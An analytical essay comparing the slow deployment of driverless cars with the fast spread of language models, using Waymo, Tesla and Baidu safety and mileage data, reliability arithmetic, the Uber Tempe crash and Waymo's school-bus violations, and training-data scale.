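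The evidence on hidden humans is less favourable to Karpathy, who admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise a car when it asks for help, dealt with 161,824 stops in California that quarter, or about one for every 200 miles. At city speeds, driving that far takes most of a working day. Waymo clearly still depends on these staff, but the figure does not suggest that they drive the cars.

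El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported that Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A test project would not normally drive that far. Level 4 taxis now operate commercially in a few cities, but Level 5 cars do not exist. Much of the dispute is about whether "self-driving" means Level 4 or Level 5.

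### Tesla and the Chinese services

Tesla is far behind Waymo in driverless miles. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car by late July 2026 and over a million by 3 September. Tesla's count for Dallas starts on 22 January, but in August *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still treated fully unsupervised operation in Austin, the service's first city, as having only just begun. In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) noted that Tesla had not made clear whether these included supervised driving.

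Counts of Tesla's fleet can also mislead, because a registered car does not necessarily carry passengers. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reported that Tesla had 1,507 cars on the Texas register of driverless vehicles in November, compared with Waymo's 1,321. In September, Bloomberg had put Waymo's fleet in its four Texas cities at roughly 500 cars, less than half the November figure, so either the fleet grew very quickly or many registered cars were not yet in service.

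The largest service in China is Apollo Go, which belongs to the internet company Baidu. It had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and had driven more than 390 million kilometres, according to Baidu (2026). By the second quarter, it had driven 350 million kilometres, of which over 240 million were driverless, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The driverless distance is about 150 million miles, compared with Waymo's 271 million.

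Apollo Go also had the year's worst breakdown. On 31 March more than 100 of its cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan, and the authorities then suspended new permits for driverless cars across China (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). In July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was issuing permits again. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only to the suburbs, and FintecDaily noted that Baidu had still not explained what caused the breakdown.

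Waymo's rival Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year. Its *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) also records an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million for the quarter, so Waymo is not the only company struggling to make driverless cars profitable.

### Whether a stall followed elsewhere

The pessimists of 2018 to 2020 made claims about other domains that can now be checked. Piekniewski argued that adding computing power no longer improved results much. GPT-3 was largely a scaled-up version of GPT-2, with more than a hundred times as many adjustable weights, and it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not. Rieser described a "general feeling of plateau" to the BBC in January 2020, about four months before OpenAI presented GPT-3 and ten months before AlphaFold's second contest result.

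Cross's forecast that shallow understanding would limit the usefulness of chatbots was partly right. Chatbots kept making confident mistakes, much as he described, but hundreds of millions of people found them useful anyway. He was wrong to assume that this weakness, which language systems shared with self-driving cars, would hold both back to the same degree.

Self-driving cars missed their predicted dates, but this did not predict a stall in other domains. The cars' capabilities kept improving during the delay. Their deployment was slow, but ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users within a year of its release, when Waymo was still operating in only a few cities.

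## How much error driving and desk work can tolerate

A natural explanation for why chatbots spread so much faster than driverless cars is that a mistake on the road can kill someone, while a bad paragraph usually wastes a minute. How much this explains depends on how reliable each job has to be. A rough estimate starts with the harm that people would tolerate from whoever does the job, which is often about what they tolerate from humans now. It then allows for the mistakes that someone catches in time:

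$$\text{allowed error rate} = \frac{\text{tolerable rate of harm}}{\text{share of errors that nobody catches}}$$

Suppose a company accepts one harmful mistake in every 10,000 pieces of work. If nobody checks the work, the system producing it can't exceed that rate. If tests and reviewers catch 99 of every 100 mistakes, the system can make one in every 100 pieces. Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine" of reliability, because it adds a nine to the success rate, as from 99% to 99.9%. In this example, checking lets the company use a system with a success rate of 99% instead of 99.99%, a difference of two nines.

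Nobody checks a driverless car's steering decisions before the car acts on them. Other drivers sometimes brake in time to avoid a crash, but the car's error rate generally can't be much higher than the rate of harm people will tolerate.

### The human standard and the 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Its benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. The rate was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

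The chance of getting through a single mile without a death, *R*, is therefore 99.9999989%, or almost eight nines. The chance of getting through *n* miles without one is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. Kalra and Paddock asked how large *n* must be before a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

$$R^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

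A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the best case, because one death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Showing that a fleet is modestly safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing any improvement, which would take their hundred cars about 500 years. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release, and suggested simulation and limited pilot services as partial substitutes.

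Lesser harms are easier to measure because they are more common. A fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it matches the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that it matches the human crash rate.

### From disengagements to deaths

Around 2018, California's disengagement reports were almost the only public data to compare with this standard. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles in 2018, the best rate of any company. The table compares this rate with the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

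| Event | Miles per event | Nines beyond Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo disengagement, 2018 | 11,017 | 0 |
| Reported crash, human drivers | 526,000 | 1.7 |
| Reported injury, human drivers | 1.3 million | 2.1 |
| Death, human drivers | 92 million | 3.9 |

Based on the last row of the table, Waymo looks about four nines short, meaning its error rate would have to fall by a factor of 10,000. Its disengagement rate was falling by 43% a year, and at that pace the reduction would take about 16 years. Yet Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

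The comparison misleads because most disengagements would not have ended in a death. Leaving aside any errors the safety drivers missed, Waymo's cars already matched the human death rate in 2018 if no more than one disengagement in about 8,300 prevented a death, and the human crash rate if no more than one in 48 prevented a reported crash. Waymo had only about 115 disengagements in California that year, far too few to estimate a proportion as small as one in 8,300, so the reports could not show whether the cars were nearly ready or dangerously far from it.

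Disengagement figures were not much better for comparing companies. The Robot Report (2019) listed GM's Cruise at 5,205 miles per disengagement, the delivery company Nuro at 1,028 and Baidu at 206. That puts Baidu nearly two nines behind Waymo. But Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic", and the state's motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2019) warned against using the reports to rank companies or judge their technology. Waymo pointed out that it deliberately sent its cars to difficult places, where a disengagement helps engineers find a fault.

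### Waymo's crash record

Crashes in driverless operation are better evidence, because no safety driver is there to prevent them. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The human figures come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo restricts them to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to people in the Waymo, in other cars or on foot.

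| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with just over 1,000 predicted by the benchmark for human drivers. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with a predicted 58. Counting each tenfold reduction in crashes as one nine of reliability, Waymo improves on human drivers by about three quarters of a nine for injury crashes and 1.3 nines for crashes with a serious injury or death.

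Waymo ran the comparison itself, which is a reason for caution, although it publishes the data and its researchers have described the methods in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo raises the human injury rate because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. The results for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't use the adjustment.

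Another objection is that the cars drive many of their miles empty, so they have fewer passengers to injure. Waymo has a good answer. It says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

The average human driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than those built between 2018 and 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

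Waymo's results also apply to a limited kind of driving. The cities in the comparison get little snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates rise late at night. The reduction in injury crashes was 96% at intersections but only 48% for rear-end collisions. Remote staff also assist the cars, so the results cannot show how safe the software would be alone. Even so, these problems would together have to be very large to cancel an 82% reduction, and Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

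### What the same mileage shows about deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and does not report them separately. It says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over 271.3 million miles, so one more or less greatly changes the result. A fleet with one death over this distance would have a measured death rate about a third of the human rate, but the 95% upper limit on its true rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

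The national rate is a poor match for Waymo's driving because it includes freeways, lorries and motorcycles. It also divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road. Waymo illustrates the problem with two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then collide, which counts as one crash in 200 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a vehicle outside its fleet, the fleet records one crash in 100 miles. The fleet appears twice as dangerous, even though its car crashed after the same distance as each human driver. A fair comparison would count the vehicles involved in fatal crashes for both human and driverless cars.

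The RAND formula also treats every mile as driven by the same driver, but Waymo pools miles from many software releases. A good record over the past two years is evidence about the latest release only if the releases behave similarly.

Waymo may not need to drive that far, however, because the 11 billion miles apply to a fleet that is 20% better than human drivers. If Waymo's true death rate were a fifth of the national one, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that its rate was below the human one. Waymo was adding about 50 million miles a quarter in 2026, so it could reach that total around the end of 2027. In the meantime, there is indirect evidence from simulations. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had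 started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the study tested only crashes that humans had, and driverless cars may have kinds of fatal crashes that humans rarely do.

### Work that people can test and throw away

Most desk work allows time between a mistake and any harm from it. Someone who asks a language model for a draft can read it and delete it. A programmer can test new code before any customer uses it, and a mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program check every step. The share of errors that nobody catches, in the formula at the start of this section, may therefore be small, so the allowed error rate can be much higher than the tolerable rate of harm.

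People can also ask for another attempt. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, and a reliable test picks out the successes, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A system that is right half the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries. A self-driving car has to get every mile right, so the chance of a failure grows with distance. At Waymo's 2018 rate, a car had a 99.991% chance of driving one mile without a disengagement, but only a 37% chance of driving 11,017 miles without one.

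Real attempts are not independent, so retrying helps less than the formula implies. When Chen and colleagues tested Codex on programming tasks, the share of tasks with at least one working program rose from 28.8% with one try to 70.2% with 100. If the tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, the share would have been practically 100%. Still, a model that failed most tasks on the first try could solve most of them eventually, whereas a car in the middle of an intersection has no comparable way to try again.

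The advantage depends on how well the work can be tested. A test suite checks only the behaviour its author thought of, so a program can pass every test and still expose customers' passwords. An essay or a business plan has no test suite, so a person has to judge it, which may take long enough to cancel much of the benefit.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy bases his expectations for AI largely on his five years at Tesla. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that a faultless Waymo ride in about 2014 had made him think the product was very close. He calls the work that followed a "march of nines", in which each nine takes the same amount of effort. A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He guessed that his team gained two or three nines in his five years there, or about two years per nine.

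If he is right, the effort needed grows with the logarithm of the failure rate:

$$\text{work} \propto \log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{failure rate}}$$

Human drivers avoid deaths with almost eight nines of reliability per mile. A system with one nine might look impressive on a short ride, but its makers would have done only about an eighth of the work. This explains how the gap between a demo and a product can last for decades even if engineers improve the system steadily. It also implies that a product needing three nines takes less than half the work of one needing eight, so tasks that tolerate more errors should not face as long a delay as driving.

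Karpathy offered the rule as a summary of experience and was unsure how many nines his own team had gained. Waymo's disengagement reports are not enough to test it. They show gains of about 0.3 of a nine in 2018, less than 0.1 in 2019 and nearly 0.4 in 2020, for a total of less than one nine. A proper test would need a record across several nines and a measure of the effort spent on each.

There is also a reason to expect later nines to take more work. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a company needs ten times as many miles to confirm a failure rate ten times lower. Its engineers also have to wait ten times as long, on average, for the next failure to study. Equal work per nine is plausible only if a growing fleet or simulation makes up the difference. Waymo had both, with more than 7 billion simulated miles by the end of 2018 and about 10 million on real roads. But simulation helps only if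 it includes the failures that real roads would produce.

### Whether production software resembles driving

Karpathy exempts "vibe coding", in which someone asks a model for a program and uses it without worrying much about the details, from the march of nines. But he told Patel that production software, the code that customers and companies rely on, has as little room for error as driving. A mistake there might leak the social security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he considered the possible damage almost unbounded. This is part of why he expects capable AI agents to take about a decade.

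Patel drew the usual contrast with human drivers, who he said make a mistake about every 400,000 miles or seven years. (A typical American drives around 13,000 miles a year, so 400,000 miles would take about 30 years.) He said a coding agent that had to work for seven years without a mistake would be much harder to release, but he accepted that it would produce seven years' worth of code in much less time because it works constantly. Karpathy added that software engineering might be the harder problem, because driving is only one of the thousands of things that people do.

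Paul Christiano had taken nearly the opposite view in 2023, when he contrasted driving with code that programmers can test. He thought that people who expected reliability to hold back AI everywhere were generalizing too much from one example. Most driving is easy, and the most important part of the job is not failing in the rare hard moments. "Most jobs aren't like that!" he wrote. He also argued that when exceptional moments matter in other jobs, they more often offer an opportunity than threaten a disaster. A researcher who has one excellent idea and nine useless ones may have had a good year, but a driver with that success rate would soon die in a crash.

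Karpathy and Christiano are partly talking about different quantities. Karpathy's argument is about how much damage a software error does once it reaches customers, and Christiano's is about how many errors get that far. An error in a bank's payment code could cause enormous damage, but the bank can still use a fallible programmer if tests, reviewers and a gradual release catch nearly every mistake. Banks already work this way with human programmers, who often make mistakes. Christiano therefore seems closer to the truth about how people write software now. Karpathy's argument becomes stronger if companies remove the reviewers to save money, or if the same model writes both the code and the tests and makes the same wrong assumption in each.

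Coding benchmarks cannot settle the disagreement, because they measure errors before anyone has tried to catch them. A more useful measure would be the share of AI-written changes that cause a serious fault after passing every check, with separate figures for code that handles money or personal data, where Karpathy's concern applies most, and for all other code. A company could learn more by randomly assigning some changes to human review and others to automatic tests alone, using staged releases to limit the damage, and counting the serious faults in each group. Similar counts would support Christiano, provided the trial was large enough to detect rare disasters. If serious faults were much more common without human review, and better models narrowed the gap only slowly, production software would look more like driving.

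## Rare events on the road and in text

Karpathy's march of nines depends on engineers continuing to find and fix failures. A company drives its cars until something goes wrong, fixes the cause and resumes driving. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called this method "drive/fail/fix" in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) and warned that it might never make the cars safe enough. The method works well if a few hazards cause most of the failures. It may hardly work if the failures come from a long tail of rare events, meaning a huge number of situations that are each rare but together common.

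### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Suppose two fleets each drive an average of 100,000 miles between hazards that their software can't handle. Fleet A faces 10 kinds of hazard, each about once per million miles. Fleet B faces 100,000 kinds, each about once per 10 billion miles. In both fleets, engineers perfectly fix the software for each kind of hazard the first time a car meets it.

If there are *N* hazards and the fleet meets each one at an average rate of *λ* per mile, the expected number left after *m* miles is

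$$N e^{-\lambda m}$$

After 10 million miles, *λm* is 10 for Fleet A, and the chance that any of its ten hazards remains is about 1 in 2,200. For Fleet B, *λm* is 0.001, so 99.9% of the hazards remain. Its engineers have made about 100 successful repairs, but its cars meet a hazard every 100,100 miles instead of every 100,000. Fleet B would have to drive about 6.9 billion miles to halve its failure rate, which would take about 35 years at the 50 million miles a quarter that Waymo was adding in 2026.

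Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) makes the same point with larger numbers. He imagined a billion miles of testing with one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, the test cars would meet each kind about ten times. If there were 100,000 kinds, they would meet only 1% of them, and fixing those would lengthen the gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. His slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", so he was describing a possibility he had not measured.

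A company could find out which fleet it resembles by recording failures for a while before repairing them. Under a statistical rule called the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past failures whose kind has appeared exactly once. After 100 failures without repairs, Fleet A would have met each hazard about ten times, so the estimate would be close to zero. Fleet B would have met about 100 different hazards once each, so the estimate would be close to 100%. The estimate depends on what engineers count as the same kind of failure, which is partly a matter of judgment.

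The example's most doubtful assumption is that each repair removes only one hazard. If Fleet B's hazards came in groups of 1,000 and one repair removed a whole group, repairs would remove about 63% of the hazards in 10 million miles instead of 0.1%. A long tail is therefore much less of an obstacle if repairs generalise widely.

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many hazards are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a permanent stop sign, or a construction worker may hold a stop sign on a pole and later turn it around to show "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, but a car should stop at the permanent sign and then go when the way is clear, while at the construction site it should wait until the worker turns the sign. A network trained on all three objects could still confuse the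 two scenes, and fixing that confusion might not help it handle a stop sign printed on a child's backpack.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash that Piekniewski cited looks at first like a typical rare event. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

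| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
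| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. It was travelling at 44 miles an hour, and at the hardest braking Uber allowed, it could have stopped in under three seconds. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

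By the time the software predicted a collision, the car could have avoided it only by braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. It relied on the safety driver to act during the delay. The car then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could only reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

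People cross city streets away from crosswalks every day, so this was not really a rare event, and any experienced driver could have told the engineers to expect it. Uber's test cars had already driven the same route about 50,000 times. The crash is better evidence that the system was carelessly designed than that driving involves endless unforeseeable events.

Uber's fix probably also covered more than one hazard. The company changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its classification changed, which should help with anything that moves into the road and is hard to classify. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That was Uber's own assessment of a crash it had already studied, so it shows little about how the software would have handled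 other situations.

A simpler system might have been enough. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

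The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down toward the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her being distracted by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

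In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*). Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone while she looked at a messaging program that Uber employees used for work.

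### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows another way that fixing problems as they appear can fail. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

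By early December, school bus cameras in Austin had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses 19 times. Waymo updated its software and formally recalled more than 3,000 cars, but the cameras recorded another illegal pass on 19 December, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. The article put the total for the school year at 22 or more, with children visible in seven of the videos. Talk1370 reported a further pass on 25 March 2026, while children were boarding.

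In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

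Tech Brew (2026) noted that many robotaxi incidents, including those with school buses, involve situations too common to count as edge cases. Waymo's engineers knew about the school bus hazard, as Fleet A's engineers would, but their first fix did not fully work.

Austin's school district also helped Waymo collect data on the buses' light patterns, but the effort failed. Koopman cites this as a sign that more training data does not always correct a behaviour. He speculates that end-to-end networks are hard to correct this way because engineers must work out which new examples will change what the network does.

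Unreliable repairs would slow Fleet A's improvement but wouldn't make it like Fleet B's. If each repair attempt had an independent 50% chance of working, Fleet A would still eliminate more than 99% of its hazards in 10 million miles. Repeated failures to fix the same hazard would be more worrying, because they would suggest a common cause.

Koopman counts school buses as an edge case because he uses the term for anything the training data covers too thinly, however common it is on the road. This definition is useful to engineers because a familiar situation can be missing from their data. But it also makes every mistake that doesn't come from faulty equipment an edge case, so such mistakes can't serve as evidence that there is a long tail of rare events.

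His own answer to rare events is remote assistance, in which the car asks a person for help. But neural networks are often overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not ask. The person also needs enough time and information to understand the scene, and the car usually can't catch the person's mistakes.

In one of the Austin incidents, on 12 January 2026, the car did request help. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

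### The long tail of language

Language has a long tail too. A few common words make up much of any large body of text, while a huge number of words appear only once or twice. Most long sentences are new, and people ask chatbots for things that no engineer foresaw. Chatbots spread despite this, so a long tail alone can't explain why driverless cars spread more slowly.

Another possible explanation is that text covers more of its rare cases. Koopman compares driving data to a sample of a million lottery tickets, which would almost certainly not include a grand prize. A collection of newspapers would mention many, because newspapers report on winners and ignore nearly everyone else. People generally write about events because they are unusual, while a car's cameras record whatever is in front of them. Text from the internet therefore probably contains far more rare events than a random sample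 of daily life would.

This coverage has gaps. Karpathy told Patel that AI agents are not very good at "going off the data manifold of what exists on the internet", meaning at tasks unlike anything in their training data. He suggested they might do better if they relied less on memorised knowledge. A newspaper report about a flooded road also lacks the camera images and steering decisions that a driving network learns from. Waymo found in a 2025 study of how its models scale that more driving data improves performance on average. Performance in the rarest cases may still not improve.

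The consequences of a miss differ even more than the coverage. Suppose a chatbot had one unforeseen failure per 100,000 requests, the same rate as the two fleets have per mile. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each made ten requests a week, they would encounter 80,000 failures a week, most of them bad answers that a reader could ignore. Waymo's fleet would have only about 40 failures a week, but any of them might be a crash. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data for its clients, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable with 99.9% reliability, while traditional carmakers have learned that the bar is closer to 99.997%. A system that is 99.9% reliable fails about 33 times as often as one that is 99.997% reliable.

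Driver assistance helps separate these explanations. It operates on the same roads as driverless cars and learns from similar data, but a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. Carmakers sold it widely years before any company ran a large driverless service. The consequences of an uncaught mistake therefore seem to explain most of the difference in how soon people could use driverless cars and chatbots. Coverage better explains why chatbots can handle so many odd requests.

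### Vision-language models and common sense

If part of the problem is that driving data covers too few rare events, text might cover some of the missing ones. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Its training data includes descriptions of floods, parades and police hand signals, so it might respond sensibly to a scene that no test car has encountered. In terms of Fleet B, adding such a model would be like repairing thousands of related hazards at once.

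Some results from 2025 support this idea. Waymo held a contest that used recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. Entrants' software planned the car's next five seconds, and a score out of ten measured how well each plan matched human raters' judgments. The winner, Poutine, a small vision-language model with further training on driving, scored 7.99. An earlier version scored 8.12 on a separate set of recordings, where the cars' actual driving scored 8.13. Nvidia also reported that its driving model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases when it produced written reasoning first.

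These averages are impressive, but Vance's objection to average scores applies to them too. The contest was open-loop, so a bad plan never put the car in a worse position it had to escape. Waymo had also sorted the recordings into known types of rare situation and given the entrants training examples. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a hazard that nobody thought to include. A stricter test would run closed-loop simulations of situations that arose after the model's training ended, and would count dangerous responses separately from needless stops.

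Companies also use these models to fix failures faster. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools that use semantic reasoning and generative AI to identify rare failures and produce targeted training. These tools could help a company like Fleet B if one failure led engineers to thousands of related ones, but Mobileye is promoting its own products. Koopman bets that artificial training data will help with some new combinations of familiar things but won't solve the whole problem. He also says that machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly at best. The contest results support his claim about uneven imitation better than his claim that machine learning has no common sense.

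Common sense would not have prevented every failure described here. In Tempe, a model that recognised a person walking a bicycle across the road could have predicted her path if it ran fast enough. The school bus failures fit the optimists' view less well. The rule about stopping is in every American driver's handbook, and the car in Austin had stopped and sent its remote assistant the right question, but it still needed a reliable way to detect whether the bus's signals were active.

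## Training data for driving and for language

Vision-language models have some common sense that driving systems can use, because researchers could train the models on enormous amounts of text. Before 2020, academics who worked on driving mostly shared recordings a few hours long. If that difference explains why AI progressed faster in language than in driving, difficulty in driving is weak evidence about any field with plentiful data. This explanation would also fit Piekniewski's 2018 diagnosis that a driving network learns too little from each example.

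### How text supplies its own answers

In supervised learning, people attach the right answer to each training example, as with the pictures labelled "cat" or "no cat". In self-supervised learning, the answer is already in the data. A training procedure shows a language model the beginning of a passage, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The procedure then looks up the token that really came next and adjusts the network's weights to make it more likely. The quantity it tries to reduce, called the loss, is

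$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it a 1% chance would have a loss of 4.6.

A language model trains by predicting the next token, so nobody has to label the text, and every token is a separate training example. Some predictions require only grammar, but to finish "She put the milk back in the", a model must also have learned something about kitchens.

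OpenAI trained GPT-2 in this way on 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The text came from roughly 8 million web pages, according to *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains that OpenAI followed links from the discussion site Reddit and kept those that users had given a score of at least three, so the users had done some of the quality control for free.

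GPT-2 learned other skills while learning to predict text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that it matched or beat three of four earlier systems at answering questions about a passage of text, without using any of the 127,000 training examples available for that task.

Driving logs also provide some training labels without human work, because they record where every road user went next. But a network can learn from those movements only after the cars, cyclists and pedestrians have been identified in the camera images and laser readings. In 2018, perception networks learned to identify them mainly from boxes that people had drawn by hand.

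### What researchers had before 2020

The table compares the training text of three language models with four public driving datasets. Hours of text are the time a person would take to read it at 250 words a minute. The size of GPT-2's corpus is a third-party estimate from *BLiMP* (2019), and GPT-3's comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The driving figures come from Caesar and colleagues, *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), and *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019).

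| Corpus | Hours | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 500,000 to read | about 8 billion tokens |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 14 million to read | 300 billion tokens |
| Codex (2021, code collected in May 2020) | no fair equivalent | 100 billion tokens |
| KITTI (2012) | 1.5 | 15,000 labelled frames |
| BDD100K (2018) | about 1,100 | 100,000 labelled frames, plus about 400,000 for tracking |
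| nuScenes (2019) | 5.5 | 40,000 labelled frames |
| Waymo Open Dataset (2019) | 6.4 | 230,000 labelled frames |

A person reading without sleep would need nearly 60 years to read GPT-2's corpus once. The pool of training data for GPT-3 included 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and OpenAI did not need to use all of them. For Codex, Chen and colleagues collected code from 54 million public projects on GitHub, which left 159 gigabytes of Python after filtering. Starting from a trained GPT model sped up training but, to their surprise, did not improve the final result. They suggested that there may have been enough code to learn from.

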